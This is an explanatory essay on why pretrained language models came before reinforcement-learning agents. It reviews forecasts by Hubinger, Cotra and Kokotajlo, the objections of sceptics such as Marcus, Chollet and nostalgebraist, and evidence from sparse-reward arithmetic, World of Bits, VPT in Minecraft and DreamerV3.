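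From 2018, the non-profit Ought studied whether people could divide difficult reasoning into small written steps that each need little context. In some of its experiments, programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. If this worked for people, a language model could eventually take over the steps. Ought hoped that many short pieces of text could add up to a long piece of reasoning, which would make a model useful on long tasks without first training it on them by RL. It later built Elicit, a research assistant, partly on GPT-3.

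### Eleven proposals, sorted by training method

In May 2020, Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), which assessed each proposal for safety and for whether it could compete with less careful ways of building AI. The overview appeared in the same week as the GPT-3 paper and refers to GPT-2 but not GPT-3, so GPT-3's results did not influence it.

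Several of the proposals use amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the model then learns to answer as the assisted person did. Repeating this should produce a stronger model each time. Sorted by how developers would train the main system, the proposals divide as follows:

| Training method | Number | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | Agents in a simulated world; approval-based amplification; narrow reward modelling; recursive reward modelling; debate |
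| Imitation | 2 | Two versions of imitative amplification |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2 | Two further versions of amplification |
| Prediction alone | 1 | Microscope AI, in which people study what a predictive model has learned |
| Left open | 1 | STEM AI, which works only on science, engineering and mathematics |

Seven of the eleven proposals use RL, so it was clearly central to how the field thought about training. But only the first depends on training agents in a simulated world. Debate, for example, trains two copies of a model to win arguments in front of a human judge. Hubinger compared this to self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, and warned that the need for a human judge would greatly reduce the amount of training data. Developers could start with a language model, since models that argue with people would have to learn language somehow.

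He wrote that large-scale RL could be much less competitive than "simple language modeling", because the agent has to keep generating new experience and learns little from each piece of it. He added that this would be "a moot point" if powerful AI needed RL anyway. But he called it "very much an open question" whether developers had to train agents explicitly, and said a system might learn to act by imitating people.

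Hubinger thought it likely that imitation learning from human language, including images and video, would be competitive for "highly-cognitive tasks such as general-purpose decision-making", but not for fine motor control. GPT-2's success also led him to expect that training powerful predictors would be competitive. These judgements have held up very well, but he was describing what each plan would need to work, and he gave no probability that language models would come before reinforcement-learning agents.

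### Cotra's horizons and Gao's language-model agent

In Ajeya Cotra's draft report "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors" (2020), different answers to Hubinger's open question lead to very different training costs. Cotra wanted to estimate when anyone could afford to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In most of her scenarios, that date depends on the horizon, the measure of delayed feedback that Finnveden took from her draft. All else equal, training on a task with a horizon of 12 days takes about a million times as much computing power as training on one with a horizon of one second.

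Cotra gave 20% of her weight to horizons between one second and about 17 minutes, 30% to those between 17 minutes and 12 days, and 15% to those between 12 days and 32 years. The remaining 35% went to other ways of estimating training compute and to the possibility that none of the methods was right. A language model that learns from each token belongs at the short end of these ranges, and an agent that learns to run a project by finding out months later whether it succeeded belongs at the long end.

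The report therefore supports the claim that language models would come first only if text prediction and a little fine-tuning are enough. Cotra didn't expect them to be enough, since she put more than twice as much weight on the medium and long horizons combined as on the short ones. In 2022 she moved towards shorter horizons, which was one reason her median date for transformative AI went from about 2050 to about 2040.

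One difficulty is that a single system can learn at several horizons. Suppose a model gets nearly all its knowledge from individual tokens, then practises on relatively few tasks that last for hours. Its average horizon is still very short, even though it ends up as an agent. The important question is how much practice it needs after pretraining, and in 2020 there was very little evidence on this.

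Two months after Cotra shared her draft, Leo Gao, a researcher in the open-source group EleutherAI, proposed a way to avoid most of the long training. In "Building AGI Using Language Models" (2020), he agreed that GPT-3 was not general AI because it had no goals and no memory of earlier conversations. But he argued that text, unlike records of Go games, contains information about the whole world. A separate program could use what the model had learned from text by describing its situation to the model in words, asking how to reach a goal, and carrying out the answer.

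Gao expected the model's knowledge to improve as its loss fell, for much the same reason as Branwen. His design supports a loose version of the foundation claim, because the agent depends on a pretrained model but gets its goals from the surrounding program rather than from RL. He presented the design as a possible route to an early form of general AI and gave no date. Developers later built many agents in roughly this way.

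### Kokotajlo's scenario, year by year

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo 2021), a year-by-year history of the next five years in which each year was the starting point for the next. GPT-3 had convinced him that general AI would probably arrive in his lifetime and perhaps within about a decade, he later told the columnist Ross Douthat. For the story, he borrowed Cotra's projections of falling computing costs. He expected the world to depart from it quickly, and invited critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

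Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the scenario with him. On language models, tools and RL, it compares with events like this:

| Year | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Huge models trained on text and images replace GPT-3. Developers fine-tune them as chatbots and start to link several prompts together. | ChatGPT appeared in November, and developers did link prompts. The best models open to the public were still variants of GPT-3. |
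| 2023 | Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, revenue covers it within about a year, and most new apps don't work yet. | Training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year. |
| 2024 | Models stop growing. They write notes to themselves but get distracted. | Developers trained some bigger models. OpenAI previewed o1, which reasons at length in text. |
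| 2025 | Developers put a pretrained model inside a larger system and train the whole with RL. It plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. | Developers applied RL to language models, but with mathematics, coding and web research. |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks, after training on many games. | Assistants came into serious use. Games had little to do with it. |

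Kokotajlo's description of tool use is impressive for 2021. He described an assistant that takes the instruction "Buy me a USB stick", searches the web, compares prices and buys one. He also imagined "bureaucracies" in which one model calls another, which is close to what developers now call agent frameworks. He told Collier that at each stage he had simply asked what the next step would be. Once a model predicts text well, developers can train it to write well, then to write notes that help it reach better answers, and then to work with other models. He thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

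The scenario was too pessimistic about the notes, though the error is fairly small for a forecast made three years ahead. In the scenario, models still drift into gibberish in 2024 even after fine-tuning, and running them for longer becomes the main source of progress in 2025. In fact, o1 was already reasoning at length in September 2024.

His prediction for 2025 is among the clearest early statements of the foundation claim. He described the pretrained model, the later RL and the resulting agent, and gave a year. But he expected the RL to use games, because he imagined language models merging with the game-playing agents of the 2010s. In 2026 he called that part "totally wrong". He hadn't worked out how much it would cost to have a model process video as it played, or how little extra money a company would make from an assistant that plays Minecraft.

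The Diplomacy prediction is harder to grade. Meta announced a strong player called Cicero in 2022, three years ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo says Cicero did as well as people only when they didn't know they were playing against an AI. Cicero also combined several fairly small models in a specialised way, so its early success shows that Diplomacy was easier than he thought but is little evidence for or against his method for building agents.

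Outside these subjects, the scenario did worse. Kokotajlo expected far more AI propaganda than anyone has found, and thought new chip factories would relieve the shortage in 2024. Scott Alexander nevertheless wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing exceptions. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on the later scenario AI 2027, so he had an interest in the earlier one looking good. Kokotajlo also deserves little credit for saying that language models would come before reinforcement-learning agents, because GPT-3 had been public for over a year when he wrote. His achievement was describing how developers would turn such models into agents, about three years before o1.

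## Those who doubted that language models led anywhere general

GPT-3 convinced Kokotajlo that general AI might be a decade away. Others tried the same kind of model and concluded that it had learned little beyond how writing sounds. Few of these sceptics expected game-playing agents to lead to general AI instead, so the fair way to judge them is by what they thought language models would never do.

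### Marcus and the trophies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had sold an AI company to Uber, made the best-known case for doubt in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a January 2020 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He treated GPT-2 as a test of an old dispute. Nativists such as Noam Chomsky think people are born with much of the structure of language and thought, while empiricists, following John Locke, think nearly all of it comes from experience. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or notion of objects, time or causes, and learned only from its training text, so if it understood what it wrote, Locke was probably right.

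Marcus granted that GPT-2 was fluent, kept to a topic and coped well with typing errors. Given a speaker who grew up in Athens, it continued that they spoke Greek. But it also produced these:

- Two trophies on a table plus another made five.
- Four plates with one cookie on each made 24 cookies.
- Someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole.
- From the facts that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there, it followed that he had only just found out she was a ghost.

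GPT-2 got about a fifth of the answers right on a small benchmark that Marcus had written. He concluded that, on a question about trophies, it could predict that a number came next but did not keep track of how many trophies there were.

Marcus also rejected Ilya Sutskever's claim that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. He replied that people understand sentences they could never have predicted, as Shakespeare's audience did when Shakespeare compared someone to a summer's day. That is true, but it shows only that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction, whereas Sutskever had claimed that perfect prediction would amount to understanding. The trophy example was a better argument, because it showed how far GPT-2 was from either perfect prediction or understanding.

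In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a hybrid approach built around cognitive models, which represent the things in a situation and how they relate. He favoured "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with symbols that a program manipulates by explicit rules. His criticism of general-purpose learning from ever more data applied to game-playing agents as well as language models.

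GPT-3 didn't change Marcus's mind. In August 2020, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who works on common sense, published a new set of failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They disclosed that their sample was not representative, because they had chosen hard questions and dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. The examples therefore show that GPT-3 made such mistakes, but not how often.

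### Alexander's reruns and bets

In *My Bet*, Alexander (June 2022) gave Marcus's questions to the latest version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. He expected a similar improvement on the next list of failures within a year or two.

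In his reply the next day, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer had gone up, but saw "zero qualitative change". He also passed on a good objection from Davis. Alexander had retested only the questions that the older models got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the new model had started to get wrong. On the full GPT-3 set, Davis found a much smaller improvement, and some answers that had got worse. The objection matters less for GPT-2. If GPT-2 would have got a fifth of the nine questions right on a second try, as on Marcus's benchmark, luck explains about two correct answers, not five or more.

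The bet in Alexander's title was about image generation, and he made it with a reader called Vitor, not with Marcus. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, often mixed up the parts of a request. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought truly fixing this was as hard as building general AI. They bet $100 on five such requests, with ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available model got every detail right in at least one of its ten pictures for three of the five requests.

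Alexander claimed victory after three months, but professional data labellers gave him only one of the five. In January 2024 they gave him two. In June 2025 an OpenAI model got all five, and Gwern Branwen, the agreed judge, ruled that Alexander had won (Alexander 2025, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*). Vitor's prediction was clearly wrong. But the terms allowed any method, and OpenAI had both enlarged its models and changed how they make pictures, so his win is weaker evidence about size than Alexander's original title, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", suggests.

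Marcus had offered Alexander a different bet, that he and Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, turned it down because he expected the same. He disagreed about whether the failures would ever stop. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right to GPT-3's 63%, and argued that a child reasons by the same processes as an adult, only worse. On this view, a model of the world is just what pattern-matching becomes when the patterns are deep enough. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on that, but didn't see how Marcus could rule it out. He offered five forecasts of his own, and Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, accepted the last two as bets:

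| Alexander's forecast | His odds | Marcus's reply |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Broadly agreed |
| By 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | "Deep learning based" is too vague |
| The first agreed general AI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too loose |
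| It also needs no deliberate shift to neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Bet accepted, with 80% on needing symbols |
| It needs no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | Bet accepted, with 90% on needing one |

Nobody can settle the last two until most people agree that general AI exists, and they may be hard to settle even then. Marcus would count it as a paradigm shift if the language model became one part of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. Alexander allowed for the bare minimum of additions, such as sensors and a longer context. Today's agents write and run programs and keep notes in files, and either man could cite that as support for his side of the bet.

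### Chollet on skill and learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had a more basic complaint about how people measured progress. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about a system's intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough practice or enough built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, and at its centre is the ratio

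generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet defines intelligence as a ratio. The numerator measures how far the test differs from what the system practised on, and the denominator adds what the system knew at the start to what it learned in practice. A system that reaches the same skill with less prior knowledge or less learning from practice is therefore more intelligent. AlphaGo Zero scores badly because it needed millions of games, so Chollet was no more impressed by reinforcement-learning agents than by language models.

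Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, but they differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers don't help much. He thought searching for short programs that reproduce the examples was a promising approach.

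For several years, results on the test supported his view. By his account, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing. Later language models have scored higher.

That is strong evidence that a system built on a language model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, and Chollet accepted it as a real advance. It is also some of the best evidence against the sufficiency claim, because making pretrained models larger had barely helped, and the jump came after OpenAI added RL. The result doesn't refute Chollet's definition, because OpenAI had trained o3 on a vast amount of text and many of the public ARC puzzles, which made the denominator of his ratio very large.

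### The missing step in the scaling argument

The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost for short, knew these models much better than most critics, having run a bot on successive versions of GPT-2 and read tens of thousands of its outputs. In 2020 nost wrote a post called "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". The disappointment was with OpenAI's tests, not with the model. A fuller argument came from nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft published with a warning that its author no longer fully endorsed it. It divides the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

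1. More computing power and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. This could continue until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have most human abilities. To predict an advanced mathematics textbook that well, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
4. The loss will fall fast enough, and bring enough intelligence with it, to matter in practice.

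nost accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. The abilities people care about might sit in the last tiny sliver of loss, too small to tell apart from noise. If reaching them takes ten times more computing power, the argument is urgent. If it takes a hundred further tenfold increases, the argument is correct and irrelevant. This is the same weakness that Branwen had found in the older case for prediction, but he thought GPT-3 had answered it by being so much smarter than GPT-2.

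nost wasn't convinced that it was. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which was 500 times smaller. Either the prompts were hiding most of what GPT-3 could do, or all that extra size had added very little. To find out, researchers would have to reward right answers, as they put food at the end of a maze for a mouse. A prompted model merely continues the text, and the likeliest continuation may be a mistake.

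Experiments by another writer, janus, supported the point about prompts. When asked to translate from French without examples, GPT-3 often produced a blank line or more French. The examples made clear that the task was translation, rather than teaching GPT-3 French. Some of the improvement in larger models could therefore come from better guesses about what they were being asked to do.

In the comments on the draft, janus objected that small improvements compound over many steps. If a task takes 100 steps and any error makes it fail, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A smooth fall in errors can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability. nost hadn't considered this argument, and had also learned of early results in which some abilities improved abruptly at around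 100 billion parameters.

But nost still doubted that larger models would reason well, and suggested in reply that they mostly store their training text in compressed form, much as a computer can compress a mathematics book without understanding it. Reasoning, nost added, also needs a critic that can reject a whole line of thought, whereas GPT-3 had to build on whatever it had already written.

nost had predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", with no kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked, and would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning. That was wrong. Even Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), grant that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics. But nost had identified what was missing fairly well. Models became much better at reasoning after developers rewarded them for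 right answers and they learned to check and discard their own attempts. nost had also allowed that language models might become parts of a general AI, which is not far from the foundation claim.

### Yudkowsky's surprise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, always believed powerful AI was possible and expects it to be lethal, but he underestimated language models as a way to build it. In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate" (2017), he used DeepMind's program as evidence in a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one simple, general design could overtake a large collection of specialised ones. He was struck that the program had needed no human games. Nothing in the post suggests that the next big advance would come from training on human writing.

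In discussions that his institute published in late 2021, Yudkowsky said that systems like GPT-3 had simpler designs and generalised more widely than he had argued for when he debated Hanson. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected stacking more layers to go, though he noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how it built the model. He was right that general designs would win, and he was open about his surprise, but he did not predict that language models would come first.

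### The sceptics in 2026

Claims that language models could not gain a particular ability have held up poorly. The psychologist Pinker, responding to Alexander, wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles and legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake one. People now use language models for all of these. In a 2025 post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd complained that Marcus was still listing weaknesses that RL-trained reasoning models had largely overcome. Pinker had also written that a model wouldn't be approaching general AI just because it stopped making such blunders, and no list of solved examples can refute that claim.

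Quattrociocchi and his co-authors similarly argue that benchmark scores are only "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence", and cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support. The definition supports their demand for success across many environments, but it's an odd choice for the rest of the argument because it measures only what a system achieves, not how.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they argue that the models need far more data than people do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) gives the example of learner drivers in Florida, who need 50 hours of supervised practice for a licence. By common estimates, a child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, over 2,000 times as many words, and later models have trained on far more. One reply is that evolution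 did some of the child's learning, but that is close to Marcus's point about innate structure.

Yann LeCun's main objections to language models now concern memory and the physical world. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, AMI, and has raised $1.03 billion to build models that predict the consequences of actions, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He grants that language models are useful, especially for code, but argues that they don't learn from new experience once they are in use. Sutton makes a similar objection. Developers have given models notes and long contexts to help them remember facts, but a person also gets better at a job by doing it.

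Marcus still thinks scaling will run out. In an October 2025 talk quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he called the scaling laws "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", not properties of the universe. By November 2026 he had shifted much of his attention to money. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argues that even if reliability is improving, it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions companies are investing.

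In 2022 he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong about scale if a GPT-10 that was "just like GPT-3", only bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. He will probably never have to post it, because developers stopped relying on size alone and added RL.

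## Why language models arrived first

The RL that developers added to language models was not new. Ziegler's team trained GPT-2 with the same algorithm used for OpenAI Five, but GPT-2 could already write English, while OpenAI Five started from random weights. A head start of that kind matters a great deal, and text was by far the easiest source of one. Some researchers knew most of the reasons language models would come first by 2020, and others could have known them.

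### The odds of ever finding a reward

Suppose an agent has to book a train ticket in ten steps. At each step it can click on 20 things, only one of which is correct, and it gets a reward only if the booking goes through. An agent that clicks at random succeeds about once in 20¹⁰ (10 trillion) tries. At a million tries a second, its first reward would take about four months. Until then, RL has no successful actions to reinforce, so the agent doesn't improve.

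A pretrained model that makes the right choice 70% of the time at each step succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about once in 35 tries. In a thousand tries it gets about 28 successes, and RL can make the choices that led to them more likely. The odds depend very steeply on how good the model is at the start:

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Average tries per success |
|---|---|
| 5% (random clicking) | 10 trillion |
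| 30% | 169,000 |
| 50% | 1,024 |
| 70% | 35 |
| 90% | 3 |

So a weak pretrained model isn't much use either, which is one reason to expect agents some time after the first good language models.

The random agent does badly in this example because it gets no reward for partial progress. If it got a reward for each correct step and remembered that step after finding it once, it would need about 20 tries per step, or 200 in all. An agent can learn Pong from scratch partly because points come often. But for the train ticket, someone has to work out the steps in advance, write a program to check each one, and repeat the work for the next task.

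### How little a reward teaches

Rewards also carry little information when they do arrive. Karpathy, talking to Patel, called learning from them "sucking supervision through a straw". He described a model making hundreds of attempts at a maths problem. A few reach the right answer, and training makes every token in those few more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered.

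If an agent succeeds with probability p, the result of one try carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than 1 bit, which it reaches when success and failure are equally likely. For the model that books one ticket in 35 tries it is about 0.19 bits, and for the random clicker about 4 trillionths of a bit. By comparison, GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats means that each token of ordinary text contains about 2.5 bits that the model failed to predict. A page of 500 tokens therefore gives it over 1,000 bits to learn from. Many of them are trivia, but the difference is huge.

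LeCun made this argument with his cake analogy well before 2020. It explains why prediction should come before RL, but not why models should predict text.

### World of Bits and the failure of Universe

OpenAI ran into the ticket problem itself. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) described a platform where agents completed tasks on the internet with a mouse and keyboard. The platform grew out of the browser side of Universe, and its developers wanted something more realistic than games. They concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

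Karpathy argued in 2025 that an agent that mashes keys and clicks around gets rewards too rarely to learn anything, even if you "burn a forest" on computing. He thinks it lacked the representations, or internal features, that a network forms in pretraining. Universe's many different environments were little help if the agent couldn't start learning in most of them.

Karpathy was speaking with hindsight, but others had described the problem at the time. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) wrote that learning stagnates when an agent cannot find a successful sequence of actions, and gave the examples of booking flights and replying to emails, where one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. They said a common remedy was to "warm-start" the agent with pretraining. The difficulty and the general form of the solution were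 therefore visible by early 2018. It was much less obvious that ordinary web pages could provide the warm start, since the Universe team had used recordings of people doing the same tasks.

Agents trained from scratch could do some web tasks. *Learning to Navigate the Web*, presented in 2019, describes an RL agent that filled in forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions. It succeeded every time in several difficult environments without any human demonstrations. A second system generated smaller practice tasks, which turned one distant reward into several nearer ones. The result shows that researchers could get around sparse reward within a well-defined set of web pages. They still needed a way to generate suitable tasks and check the results, and the agent learned little that would help it outside those pages.

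OpenAI came back to the idea in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, whose computer-using part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". Issa Fulford, who worked on it, told interviewers that the model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL begins. She called the RL data "minuscule" compared with the pretraining data.

Her colleague Casey Chu had a rival explanation for the improvement, which was his guess that training used something like 100,000 times as much computing as in 2017. But random search gains little from such an increase. In the ticket example, 100,000 times as many tries lets a random agent manage just under four more steps. The extra computing probably helped mainly because OpenAI could use it on a model that no longer had to search at random.

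### Minecraft with and without pretraining

The best direct comparison comes from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI agent that played with a mouse and keyboard, as people do, at 20 actions a second. A player already facing a tree has to keep attacking for 60 actions in a row to get a single log. The team estimated that an agent acting at random would do this once in 2⁶⁰ tries, or about once in a billion billion.

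There are huge numbers of Minecraft videos online, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. So the team paid people to play while software recorded their keys, and collected about 2,000 hours. They used these recordings to train a network that works out each action from the frames before and after it, and it got 90.6% of key presses right. They then used it to label 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network on the labeled video to predict the player's next action from the earlier frames alone. This is much like predicting the next token, with actions in place of words.

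Finally, the researchers used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding them for each new item on the way. A skilled player usually takes more than 20 minutes to make one.

| Starting point for RL | Reward reached | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Never collected logs reliably |
| Pretrained on online video | About 13 | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
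| Same, with extra training on videos of the early game | 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The skilled players the team hired made the pickaxe in 12% of their attempts, but the best agent found diamonds slightly more often than they did.

Rewards for each item didn't help the random agent, because it couldn't get even the first one. The agent that stopped at smelting had a similar problem later in the game. It had seen players smelt iron, but was probably too unlikely to do so itself for RL to find and reinforce the behaviour. RL also needed a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained network. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 games, apparently because the agent forgot skills it would need later while it was practising the early ones.

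This is strong evidence for the broad form of the foundation claim, that RL works far better on top of pretraining. It is weaker evidence about language, because the pretraining used videos of the same game. It also came two years after GPT-3, so no forecaster in 2020 could have cited it, although AlphaStar had already provided some evidence for the same claim.

### Text is a record of actions

Minecraft videos needed this extra work because they don't record the player's actions. An email, by contrast, contains every word its writer typed, so a model that learns to predict those words also learns something about how to write the email. Baker and colleagues gave the missing actions as a reason pretraining had not spread to games, robots and computer use as it had to language.

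They estimated that paying people to record as much play as they had found online would have cost millions of dollars. Their method needed only a small set of recordings, which cost about $2,000. But somebody had to invent that method first, whereas GPT-2's developers could simply download 8 million web pages.

Environments also take a lot of human work, because they break in ways that only people notice. When Google DeepMind researchers prepared Minecraft for a different agent, they found by playing it that the game sometimes ended as soon as the diamond ore broke. The diamond was still on the ground, so an agent that had done everything right got no reward. People who had tried to read scores off the screen for Universe already knew about this sort of work in 2016. By 2020, the extra work was one of the most obvious reasons that language models came first.

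### Breadth, on both routes

Easily available text mattered more because models learned to do more than imitate it. Amodei told Patel he thinks this happened because GPT-2 was trained on web pages, which covered a much broader range than the fiction used to train GPT-1.

He is probably right, but GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so comparing the two models isn't enough to show how much of the change came from broader training text. OpenAI's 2017 network trained on Amazon reviews is some evidence for his view, since it did well on film reviews and poorly on image captions. By early 2019 there was decent evidence that training on broad text produces transfer, but it became clear how much only with GPT-3.

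Training on a wide range of tasks helps agents too. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind system that generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games for agents to practise in. The system adjusted the training tasks to the agents' behaviour, and each generation of agents started by learning from the best of the previous one, without human demonstrations. On games held back from training, the agents failed completely on only a small percentage, all of which were impossible for people as well. With a little more training, they could also play some quite different games.

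Agents trained from scratch can therefore generalise. XLand's agents did what the Universe team had hoped for, but within a world that DeepMind had designed. That world contained no French, tax law or train tickets, so the agents couldn't learn about them, whereas the web already contained all three. XLand also came fourteen months after GPT-3, so language models still came first.

### Diamonds without human data

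DreamerV3, a later agent from Google DeepMind, poses a more serious challenge to the sparse-reward argument. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that it collected diamonds without human data, in a Minecraft environment that had needed repairs.

DreamerV3 has three networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model learns to predict what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. The critic estimates how good each predicted situation is, and the actor chooses actions. The actor practises mostly inside the world model's predictions, about 15 steps at a time, so it can learn a lot from each real game. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Each used a single GPU for nine days, while VPT's pretraining used 720 older GPUs for about as long.

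DreamerV3's task was easier than VPT's in several ways. DreamerV3 could craft an item with one action, while VPT had to drag materials around a menu. The team also made it easier to break blocks, because an agent acting partly at random struggles to hold down a key. With these controls, some older RL methods also got as far as an iron pickaxe starting from random weights. Like VPT, DreamerV3 got rewards along the way, one for each of twelve items, but with the easier controls an agent could reach the first ones by chance. Even so, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of games by the end of training.

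DreamerV3 shows that better algorithms can do some of what human data did for VPT, but its results also fit the case for prediction. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the world model from learning by reconstructing what the agent saw, performance fell much further than when they stopped it from learning from rewards. Most of the useful learning came from prediction, even though the agent had no human data. The researchers suggested that later versions might pretrain on internet video.

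*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a successor, Dreamer 4, that learned to get diamonds entirely from recorded play, with 100 times less data than VPT. The researchers also trained agents to copy human players and found that, at least for this game, their own world model was a better starting point than Gemma 3, one of Google's language models.

When the DreamerV3 work appeared in Nature in April 2025, Hafner told Scientific American that it was "a significant step towards general AI systems". He may be right, as the algorithm handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, from Atari games to simulated robots. But the team had not yet trained one world model across all these domains, and left that to future work.

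### Did OpenAI simply choose text?

Perhaps text came first because a few people at one company believed in it. Branwen gives the best version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He thinks pretraining would have worked even with the older recurrent networks, but it needed more data and computing than anyone would risk paying for until a few believers got several million dollars. He quotes Sutskever, who said that it took "conviction" as well as data and computing. On this view, DeepMind and Google Brain could have built GPT-3 and lacked only the belief. With different people in charge, the same money might have gone into a much larger version of Universe.

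The order is hard to explain by funding alone, because agents got the money first. AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five had already used computing power of roughly the same order as GPT-3. If funding decided the order, these projects had a good chance to produce something broad, although their developers aimed at single games and spent little of the money on variety.

Sales can't explain the beginning of the lead either. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users only after training it, and Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue was still zero at the start of 2023. Once people were paying for language models, companies had an obvious reason to build more of them and neglect the alternatives. Sales therefore probably explain much of how far language models have pulled ahead since 2022. The hope of sales may have mattered earlier, because OpenAI had changed its corporate structure to raise money for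 larger models.

Evidence in Branwen's own essay also suggests that the outcome didn't depend entirely on OpenAI. He lists several large language models that came before GPT-3, including Meena and T5 from Google, Megatron from Nvidia, CTRL from Salesforce, and Turing-NLG from Microsoft. Some of these teams may have been following OpenAI's example, so they don't count as fully independent. But with so many companies enlarging text models, one of them would probably have reached GPT-3's scale eventually, though it might have taken years, given how slowly they responded once GPT-3 existed. OpenAI's choices probably had a large effect on when a model of that scale arrived, and a much smaller effect on whether it came before reinforcement-learning agents.

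A direct test would be to spend as much as GPT-3 cost on training agents from random weights, in the widest range of generated environments anyone can build. Evaluators would then give the agents and a language model tasks that neither team had chosen. If the agents did well, funding and conviction would look much more important in explaining why language models came first. Nobody has much commercial reason to pay for this test.

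Repeating the VPT comparison with several budgets and task lengths would be cheaper. If funding was the main problem, agents trained from scratch should catch up as the budget grows, even on long tasks. If the ticket arithmetic is right, they should catch up on short tasks but stay far behind on long ones, unless someone supplies rewards along the way.

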